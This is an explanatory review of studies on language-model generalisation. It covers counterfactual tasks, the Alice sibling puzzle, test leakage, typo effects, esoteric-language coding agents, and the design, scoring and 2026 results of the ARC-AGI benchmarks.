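*Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) compared ordinary and altered versions of 11 tasks. Besides addition, the altered versions included chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, guitar chords for unusual tunings, and a version of the Python programming language that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. GPT-4 and three other models mostly did much worse on the altered versions, and some arithmetic scores fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

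A model might fail simply because it doesn't understand what "base 9" means. To check this, the researchers also asked models for the number after a given one (in base 9, 20 comes after 18). GPT-4 usually passed these checks and still did worse on the altered tasks.

The models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. This suggests that familiarity mattered more than similarity to base 10. Giving GPT-4 up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between its performance in base 10 and in other bases, but much of the gap remained in bases 9, 11 and 16.

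The models still usually beat chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the ordinary version tended to do better on the altered one too, so they were not just reciting. Wu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist. They also acknowledge that an altered task may be harder in itself. For example, base 11 has an extra digit to keep track of.

One way to judge whether an alteration makes a task harder is to give both versions to people. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with analogy puzzles on which GPT-3 had earlier matched or beaten university students. In one kind, the solver sees a string of letters change and has to change another string in the same way. The altered version comes with a reordered alphabet, as in this example, where "b" and "u" have changed places:

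| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Order of letters | a b c d e … s t u v | a u c d e … s t b v |
| Example | a b c d → a b c e | a u c d → a u c e |
| Question | q r s t → ? | q r s t → ? |
| Answer | q r s u | q r s b |

On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people were right 75.4% of the time, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger, especially when symbols replaced the letters. On the hardest problems, people were right 26.0% of the time and GPT-4 19.5%, and changing the alphabet made little difference to either.

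The other main test used three-by-three grids of numbers with one missing, such as 2 3 4, 3 4 5 and 4 5 blank.

| Version of the grid | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Blank at the bottom right, as usual | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random position | 77.1% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 did better than people on the usual layout and handled symbols well, so not every alteration hurt its performance. But its score fell by more than 30 points when the blank was moved, even though it could correctly identify where the blank was.

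Some researchers dispute that such results show a weakness at analogy. *Response* (2023) described an early test of GPT-3 with a shuffled alphabet, and Lewis and Mitchell published similar results before their 2024 paper. In reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4 did about as well as people on shuffled alphabets when it could run code. It attributes the weaker results to a specific difficulty with counting, which a model must do to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet. This is plausible for the letter problems, but it doesn't explain the grid problems, since moving the blank requires no extra counting.

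### Alice and her brothers

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made a smaller change, replacing the names and numbers in school word problems from a popular test called GSM8K. Scores varied between versions, though the strongest models still did fairly well. Adding one irrelevant remark to a problem lowered some models' scores by as much as 65%.

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, found much larger swings with an easier problem. It asks how many sisters Alice's brother has if Alice has three brothers and six sisters. The answer is seven, because Alice is his sister too. If Alice has M sisters, her brother has M + 1.

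The researchers made four versions of the problem that differed only in the numbers, none of them above seven, and gave each version to each model at least 30 times. GPT-4 was right nearly every time on one version and almost never on another. With 60 attempts at each, chance would rarely change a score by more than about 13 percentage points. Averaged over the four versions, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models scored below 40%, and many never got the answer right.

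To find out what went wrong, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, how many siblings Alice has, and how many girls there are in total. The models did well on all of these, even those that scored close to zero on the original question. The last question has the same answer as the original, M + 1, so the models could count Alice among the girls in the family but did not reliably count her among her brother's sisters.

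The researchers conclude that the models fail to recognise that the four versions share one structure. The control questions are somewhat easier because none requires looking at the family from the brother's side, and the models may be unreliable at that step. But this wouldn't explain why their accuracy depends so much on the numbers. Asking a model several times and taking its most common answer doesn't help, because on the versions where the models did badly, that answer was wrong. The models also often defended wrong answers with confident explanations.

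The evidence comes from a few similar puzzles, each tested with only a few sets of numbers. It shows that language models can fail this way on very easy problems, but not how common these failures are.

### Test problems in the training text

An altered problem can become familiar to later models once someone publishes it. Test questions and their answers spread through papers, forums and code repositories, and may end up in the text that companies collect for training, which is called leakage or contamination. A model trained on leaked questions can score well by remembering the answers.

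The Alice puzzle became public in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released the following month, solved all four versions nearly every time, and also did so when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on a closely related, unpublished puzzle that featured both Alice and Bob. The researchers suspect that the published puzzle had leaked into its training data. To test whether leakage could produce this pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model that had scored close to zero, on examples of the original puzzle. It then did very well on the original and the Bob version, but still failed on the unpublished one.

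This shows only that leakage could explain Claude's scores. A month is a short time for a puzzle to get into a new model's training data, and Claude may just have improved at the simpler form.

If the training text is available, researchers can search it for long runs of words from the test. If it isn't, they need indirect methods. Sharma and Chopra, who created EsoLang-Bench, review several of them:

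- Researchers can write a new test that closely matches the old one. Some models scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a fresh set of problems in the style of GSM8K.
- They can change the order of the options in a multiple-choice test, which lowered accuracy by up to 13% on a widely used exam called MMLU. This can reveal that a model has memorised the position of the answer, but it can also reflect an ordinary preference for certain positions.
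- They can look for statistical traces of the test. The questions in a test usually have no natural order, so a model that never saw the file should find every order about equally probable. If it gives the published order a higher probability than each of 999 shuffled copies, the odds of this happening by chance are 1 in 1,000.

The statistical method requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies don't always give. None of the three methods can reliably detect leakage if a model trained on reworded versions of the questions. Some test makers avoid the problem by continually adding new questions, so that a model can be tested only on those written after its training ended.

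### Inside a model as its input becomes less familiar

Misspelling a few words changes a problem even less than changing its numbers does. *At the Edge of Understanding* examines how typos affect a model's internal activity, starting with the small model trained on typo-free children's stories. At each step in reading a text, this model computes lists of 512 numbers. The researchers trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list from as few as possible of 4,096 building blocks, called features. It needs relatively few features to rebuild the lists from normal stories.

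When every word contained a typo, the text activated nearly 30% more features on average than the clean text. The number of active features rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, which fits the view that being outside the training distribution is a matter of degree. Counting active features doesn't require knowing the right answer to a question. The second network also rebuilt the internal numbers less accurately for text with many typos.

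The researchers call the extra features spurious and suggest that they distract the model. Some may simply represent the fact that a word is misspelt, which a careful reader would notice too. But typos did lower scores in larger models. With typos in only 5% of the words in MMLU questions, accuracy fell as follows:

| Model | Clean questions | 5% of words misspelt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
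| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

Llama had more active features as it made more errors. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to the internal numbers of the other two models, so the researchers could measure only those models' scores. The effect was similar but somewhat weaker on a version of the exam designed to avoid leaked questions, so part of the drop may come from typos disrupting memorised wording.

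In another experiment, the researchers adjusted Llama so that its features for error-filled speech transcripts became more like those for clean text. Its accuracy at answering questions about the transcripts rose from 49% to 58%. But its accuracy on clean text also rose, from 60% to 68%, so the adjustment must have done more than undo the effect of the errors.

### What reasoning models improved

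GPT-5-thinking-nano, released in 2025, is a small reasoning model. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering, usually by reinforcement learning or by imitating another model's reasoning. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost fewer points to typos than the other two models, but it still lost almost five, even though most of its written reasoning indicated that it had spotted the misspelling.

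Nezhurina and colleagues found a similar mixture of progress and remaining weakness in reasoning models from 2024 and early 2025. They replaced Alice's siblings with male and female friends to reduce the risk of leakage. This table compares scores on that puzzle with scores on MATH-500, a test of much harder mathematics:

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
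| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| Qwen-32B trained on R1's reasoning | 94.3% | 0.3% |

The larger reasoning models did far better than the largest conventional models, which averaged well below 20% on this and two harder puzzles of the same kind. Even s1.1-32B, which was trained only to imitate a small number of written solutions to other problems, improved a great deal. But DeepSeek-R1 and most of the others still did well with some numbers in the puzzles and badly with others. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% and varied only slightly. That may be real progress, but Nezhurina and colleagues cannot rule out that the puzzles were in OpenAI's training data, which is secret.

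By early 2025, reasoning models failed less often on average, and the results of the best closed models barely depended on the numbers used. There is less evidence about later models. *Semantic Deception* (2025), which replaces the digits in sums with misleading symbols, includes an example in which OpenAI's o3 worked out that it had to add 34,825 and 6,071 but answered 9,496 instead of 40,896. This single attempt shows only that the error can happen.

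### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Puzzles with long solutions led to a better-known argument about reasoning models. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

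In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple asked reasoning models for complete lists of moves in four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, solved small puzzles but failed completely above a certain size. Near that size, they began to write less before answering, although they had room for more. Giving them the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped.

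Critics replied that some of the failures were not failures of reasoning. The models could write at most about 64,000 tokens, which are words or word fragments. Even at five tokens per move, the solution for fifteen disks would take about 164,000 tokens. When critics instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. Another puzzle requires pairs of people to cross a river under certain restrictions. It has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers had counted the models' answers to these versions as wrong.

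These objections rule out the largest puzzles as evidence, but some failures remain. The models also generally failed with ten disks, where a solution fits easily within the limit. But even rare errors add up over 1,023 moves, so this failure is better evidence about how reliably the models execute the method than about whether they know it.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve the five-disk Tower of Hanoi in 31 moves, but it usually failed to solve a smaller river puzzle, with three pairs, that has a solution in 11. The length of the solution can't explain this. Familiarity might, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi are all over the internet, while this river puzzle is rarer. But the two puzzles also need different kinds of planning. Nezhurina and colleagues make the related criticism that puzzles of different sizes also differ in difficulty and number of steps, which makes it hard to tell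 why a model fails. Changing only the numbers in the Alice puzzle avoids this problem.

### Familiar programs in obscure languages

EsoLang-Bench keeps the problem the same and changes the programming language. The best models solved all 80 problems in Python but at most 11.2% of them in any of five obscure languages. All the problems they solved in those languages were from the easiest quarter. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by less than one point on average.

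GPT-5.4, the model with the best result, made different kinds of errors in different languages. In the three rarest languages, between 70% and 100% of its programs broke the language's rules and couldn't run. In Brainfuck and in Befunge-98, a language whose programs move through a two-dimensional grid, more of its programs ran but gave wrong answers. It often had the right approach but got details wrong, such as which memory cell to use.

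Sharma and Chopra wrote in an early abstract that high scores on ordinary coding tests increasingly reflect memorisation rather than genuine reasoning. In the abstract of their May 2026 revision, they more cautiously described the languages as a test of how well models generalise beyond their training distribution. Later results support the more cautious wording.

The first improvement came from letting models work as coding agents, which can edit files, run programs and correct their mistakes. In March 2026 the EsoLang-Bench website reported a best agent score of 13.8%, for OpenAI's Codex on Brainfuck. Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, then gave six agents a permanent workspace for each language, unlimited test runs and up to three submissions per problem. They left out Unlambda because its programs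 ran too slowly. Averaged over the other four languages, GPT-5.4 solved 99.7% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 86.9%.

In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, these two agents often wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. In one case, Opus wrote a 1,884-character Brainfuck program by hand, and it failed. Opus then wrote a Python generator that produced a 24,500-character Brainfuck program, which passed every test. Python let Opus name memory cells and reuse working pieces of code, so it didn't have to track every position in a long string of symbols.

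Sharma and colleagues tested how much this mattered by forbidding it. Together with the earlier results, this gives the following numbers of Brainfuck problems solved out of 80:

| Conditions | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, with documentation only | 2 | not tested |
| Up to five attempts, with error messages | 5 | not tested |
| Agent, writing Brainfuck directly | 29 | 27 |
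| Agent, allowed to generate it with Python | 79 | 64 |

Working as an agent helped considerably even without Python, but the generators helped more. JavaScript worked almost as well as Python for this purpose, so the benefit came from having a familiar language to work in. In effect, the agents turned an unfamiliar task into a familiar one. This is a useful form of generalisation, but it doesn't show that a model can write Brainfuck as well as it writes Python.

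Weaker agents did not benefit in the same way. Kimi K2.5 averaged 11.3% and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 24.7%, although all six agents scored between 73% and 80% on a common test of ordinary software work. Describing the generator strategy to the weaker agents hardly helped. Giving them working Python helper code, without solutions to any of the problems, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 Brainfuck problems to 64 and GPT-5.4 mini from 5 to 53, but Haiku only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini apparently could use the strategy but couldn't write the helper code themselves.

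Sharma and colleagues do not claim that these languages were absent from the agents' training. The problems were also short, standard exercises, and the agents could run every program to see what it did. An agent working with a company's private programming language could often run its programs too, but someone asking a question like the one about Alice's brother usually has no program that can check the answer.

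## ARC-AGI: puzzles and games whose rules must be worked out

The models in EsoLang-Bench had documentation for each unfamiliar language, but test-takers in ARC-AGI have to work out the rules themselves. They see either a few solved examples of a puzzle or a game without instructions. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, defines AGI as a system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

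### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, introduced the first test in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. KataGo, for example, trained on tens of millions of games of Go, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime. It plays better than any person, but this is little evidence of how quickly it would learn a different game.

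Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system turns what it knows and experiences into new skills. In a much simplified form, his measure for a single task is

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty is high when the test requires much more than the practice did. Suppose two players start with the same knowledge of cards and become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand. The first is more intelligent by this measure. The full formula averages over many tasks, so learning one kind of task efficiently isn't enough for a high score.

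A test that compares people with machines this way has to control what both already know. Chollet limited his puzzles to what psychologists call core knowledge, basic ideas that people seem to have from early childhood. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on its newest test, lists them: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or have an inside, things fall and bounce, and some objects pursue goals. The designers of the test's games also avoid numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go".

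### A grid puzzle

In ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then applies the rule to a new grid. Here is a made-up puzzle, easier than most real ones, in which dots are black cells, G is green and Y is yellow:

```
Example 1     . G G G .          . G G G .
              . G . G .    →     . G Y G .
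              . G G G .          . G G G .
```

Example 2     G G G . G G G      G G G . G G G
              G . G . G . .  →   G Y G . G . .
              G G G . G G G      G G G . G G G

Test          G G G G .
              G . . G .    →     ?
              G . G G .
              G G G . .
```

In the first example, the black cell inside the green square turns yellow. In the second, the shape on the right has a gap, and its middle stays black. Most people would conclude that yellow fills any area that green completely encloses, so the three black cells inside the test shape should turn yellow.

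Both examples also fit a rule that turns a black cell yellow if the cells above, below, left and right of it are all green. No cell in the test grid meets this condition, so a solver using this rule would leave the grid unchanged. As with the two curves through ten points, the examples alone do not determine which rule is right. People prefer the first rule because they already have the idea of an inside and an outside.

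Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. People take about 30 seconds on average to solve one. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%. ARC-AGI-2, which followed in March 2025, has the same format but often requires applying several rules in sequence or working out what a symbol in the grid stands for. Its puzzles take people about 300 seconds, and at least two members of the public solved each one.

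### A game without instructions

The third test, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the puzzles with short games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to submit a move.

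The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes part of a game called cd82. One key rotates a container, another pours paint, and there is a small picture in the top left corner. The player has to learn what the keys do by pressing them, notice that the container's position determines where the paint goes, and guess that the aim is to reproduce the picture, since nothing on the screen explains this. To win a level, the player has to line up the container before pouring the paint.

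Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out the rotating key by its fourth move and the pouring key by its sixth, but it never combined the two facts into a plan. ARC Prize found this pattern repeatedly when it studied 160 games played by Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The models also mistook new games for famous ones, such as Tetris and Pong. In a game about combinations of keys, GPT-5.5 thought it might be playing Breakout, an arcade game with a ball and a wall of bricks, and wasted its moves. The picture models that counted three stripes on an Adidas logo that had four made a similar mistake. In both cases, the models followed a familiar pattern instead of what they were shown.

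The designers tried to keep the games different from each other. They tested whether one program could solve two games in less than half the combined length of two separate solutions. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They also ran random players, which should win a level less than once in 10,000 attempts. The first level is an exception because it serves as a tutorial. In one game, ls20, random play wins the first level once in 355 attempts.

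Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize tests commercial models on another 55, called the semi-private set, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, so practising on the public games should help only a little.

### Scoring the games

ARC Prize scores a model on how many actions it needs, compared with people playing the same game for the first time. For each level that the model completes,

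level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the model needs 20, the model scores (10/20)² = 25%. If the model needs 100, the formula gives 1%, but ARC Prize stops a model after about five times the human number of actions, so it would stop this one after about 50 and give it zero. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking doesn't lower the score.

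Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error heavily. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. A model that plays the first three levels as efficiently as a person and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. A model that completes all five with twice as many actions as a person scores 25%. The final score is the average over all games.

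ARC Prize set the human baseline by recruiting members of the public in San Francisco and having ten of them try each game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the rules as first published in March 2026. The baseline was then the second-best of the ten players, and a model could score at most 1 on a level. In the April revision of the paper, the baseline for a level is roughly the median of the people who completed it. A model can also earn extra credit for beating the baseline by up to 15%, which can make up for slower play on other levels, but its total for a game still can't exceed 100%.

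The score depends a good deal on the baseline. Suppose five people complete a level in 8, 10, 14, 20 and 30 actions, and a model takes 28. The model scores (10/28)², or 13%, against the second-best person, and (14/28)², or 25%, against the median. In the revised paper, Claude Opus 4.6's score at launch is 0.50% instead of 0.25%.

ARC Prize often states that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each game. For many games, six or more did. An average person would score well below 100%, because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck.

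### From 20% to saturation, and from 0.5% to 81%

The winner of the first ARC-AGI-1 competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private puzzles with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the record rose from 33% to 55.5% during the 2024 competition. Much of the progress came from test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the examples in a puzzle before the network answers.

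Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 and o3, then scored much higher. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the latest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they could not reason before answering. With reasoning, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026.

The competition has much tighter limits on computing power, and scores there rose more slowly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports a winning score of 24.03% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2025. The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%, and four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. According to her team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize*, the system ran on open-source AI without internet access.

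On ARC-AGI-3, commercial models went from almost nothing to high scores in nine months. These are scores on the semi-private games with ARC Prize's standard software:

| Model | Date in 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% |
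| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% |

The December scores come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a small technology news site about the results ARC Prize announced on 4 December. Chen's press release confirms the date and the competition results but does not cover the commercial models, so the last three rows are less certain than the others.

Some of the increases in the table are very large. Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% only three months before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. He remarked in July that, by simple extrapolation, models would saturate the test by the end of the year. By December they had done so with other software, but not quite with the standard software.

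### What a model keeps between moves

A model's harness is the software that gives it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. A language model's weights don't change during a game, so the model can use what it learned on earlier moves only if the harness feeds that information back.

ARC Prize's standard harness passes the model's written reply on to the next move but discards its private reasoning. The model can leave itself notes in the reply. Suppose a model playing the game cd82 works out that a key rotates the container, but replies only with the name of the key. On the next move, it may have to work this out again.

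The other kind of harness, a provider adapter, uses memory features that the model's developer offers its customers. OpenAI's adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one move to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so a complete record of a long game soon exceeds what a model can take in. When the record gets too long, the adapter replaces older material with a summary, a step called compaction.

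OpenAI argued for these two features in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of the game cd82. With both features on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports an overall score of 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 30.2% for Opus 5.

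That comparison is probably unfair to Opus 5, because OpenAI seems to have used the easier public games. The 38.3% score is almost five times GPT-5.6 Sol's official 7.8% on the semi-private games, not three times. It is about three times the 13.3% that Zeng, Wang and colleagues report for the model on the public games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*.

In September, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for different amounts of reasoning:

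| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, OpenAI's adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, OpenAI's adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

With the standard harness, more reasoning made the test cheaper because Astra needed fewer actions and so fewer requests to the model. With the adapter, the amount of reasoning barely mattered. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning was off. There should have been little private reasoning to keep in that case, so much of the adapter's benefit probably came from a better record of earlier moves.

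Constantin's title is too strong. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same two features in July and scored 38.3%, apparently on easier games. The adapter lets a strong model use what it has found out, but a weaker model gains much less from it.

The main argument for the standard harness is that it treats all models alike. When models use different adapters, it is hard to tell whether one is better than another or just has better software. Many news reports in September compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra used the adapter and Sol used the standard harness. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%.

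ARC Prize also worries about harnesses that contain their designers' own ideas about the games. In an early test, Duke University researchers built a harness after studying three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one public game, but on another the model scored 0% with or without it. Much of the intelligence behind a gain like this may be the researchers' rather than the model's.

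OpenAI's adapter is different because it contains nothing about the games and OpenAI's other customers can use the same features. Chollet accepted this distinction in July. He ruled out harnesses built for the test but allowed general settings available to everyone, as long as ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost. He acknowledged that this could make it harder to compare companies fairly.

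The standard harness seems better for ranking models, and the adapter seems better for comparing a model with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Nobody would consider the testers' scores fair if they had to start each move with only their own written notes. With the adapter, Astra had essentially saturated the test in September. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with its adapter in December and Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5%, 48 points above Gemini's score with the standard harness.

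### Whether the scores show general ability

How these models play is the best evidence that they have acquired something general. ARC Prize found that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 wrote equations for reflections in one of the games without anyone telling it to. By contrast, the earlier Opus 4.7 noticed what each key did in the game cd82 but didn't combine those facts into a model of the game.

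A few months earlier, people had to build this way of playing into the harness. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. They report about 99% on the public games with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. ARC Prize has not verified this, and the figure is somewhat inflated because they replayed low-scoring games with the stronger model and kept the better result. Still, it suggests that older models could already reason about such games if someone organised their work for them. Astra apparently needed much less such help.

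Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. This figure must refer to the adapter, because a model that played so efficiently could not have averaged only 62.7%. Random guessing can't explain this result, and memorised solutions could explain it only if the hidden games had leaked.

But Chollet's definition counts experience from before the test as well as actions, and Astra's training included far more text and practice than anyone could get through in a lifetime. ARC Prize chose to count only actions because they are easy to compare between people and machines. The comparison can look quite different on other measures, such as money. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid each tester at most $140 per session plus $5 for each game solved, and a session covered about nine games, so a human attempt cost around $20.

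#### Practising the format

A harder problem is that companies can train models for a kind of test without seeing its hidden questions. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper explains how this could work for the older grid puzzles. A developer has a model invent and solve new puzzles, then uses a verifier, a program that checks answers, to pick out the correct solutions. The developer trains the model on the reasoning behind those solutions and repeats the process. After millions of such puzzles, the hidden ones may no longer be very far from the training data.

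ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether or not the companies intended it. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the puzzles used numbers for colours, and the prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor which number meant which colour. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which is what those numbers mean in the public puzzles. This shows that Gemini's training had included the format, but not how extensively or how much that raised its score.

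The same could apply to ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder points out that Opus 5, unlike earlier models, was developed after the games' format became public. Anthropic could have rewarded exploration and rule-finding in similar games during training. It has not explained the improvement, and nobody has shown that it trained on the actual test games.

Researchers can look for this kind of training by testing models on games with a different design. Guanghan Ning's Witness is a private set of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.8 had scored 1.5%. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

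Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, but Witness can't be used to tell what data Anthropic used. ARC-AGI-3's scoring may also explain part of the difference between the two tests, since halving the number of actions quadruples the score for a level. The results for Opus 5 don't show how GPT-6 Astra or the December models would do on Witness.

A high score still means something if the model has practiced the format. Lake and Baroni's networks learned to handle new words by training on many small grammars, and a model might learn to explore new games in much the same way, though it would still have to work out each one. But in Chollet's terms, the same score is less impressive after a lot of relevant practice, and it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks that aren't games.

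#### Small models that do only this

Some small, specialised systems do surprisingly well on these puzzles, which suggests that solving them may not require general ability. The Tiny Recursive Model, which won an award from ARC Prize, has about 7 million weights and scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC, which starts each puzzle with no earlier training, scored 20% to 34% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million weights that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard in 2026.

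In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural networks and instead searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33% of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of about $0.000035 per puzzle.

These scores are far below those of the best commercial models, so small specialised systems can't explain all the progress. By Chollet's standard, a system that learns a puzzle from its three or four examples is also doing something right, even if it can do nothing else. It lacks the breadth that his formula requires, which a score on one kind of puzzle can't measure.

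Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, slightly above GPT-6.2 Astra's score with the standard harness, and Chen's team came second, 1.4 points behind. The competition used different private games, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Teams built the competition systems specifically for the test, so a high score doesn't show that those systems could do most of the work people do. The case that a commercial model has general ability therefore has to rest partly on what else the same model can do. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI.

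### ARC-AGI-4

With ARC-AGI-2 effectively saturated, ARC Prize is working on a fourth test. Faisal reports that it hopes to launch the test in the first quarter of 2027. The test is meant to measure the difference between applying known ideas and creating new ones, which the organisers call the invention gap. Case and Danger describe its subject as open-ended innovation.

In the first three tests, people designed each puzzle or game around rules that the solver could find, and a program could check the result. It is less obvious how a program could check whether an idea is both new and good.

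## AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026

In mathematics, a program can check whether a new idea works, even if it can't judge whether the idea is any good. Open problems are also a good test of the claim that AI models only repeat their training data, because the training data can't contain a proof that nobody has found. In 2026, AI models produced many proofs of open problems, some reportedly from a single prompt and some with a lot of help from people.

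### From test questions to open problems

FrontierMath is a collection of hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research organisation. A program can check the answers. When Epoch released the hardest level, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that had defeated every model. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the set between them and cut it from 50 problems to 43. These weren't open problems, since the people who set them already knew the answers.

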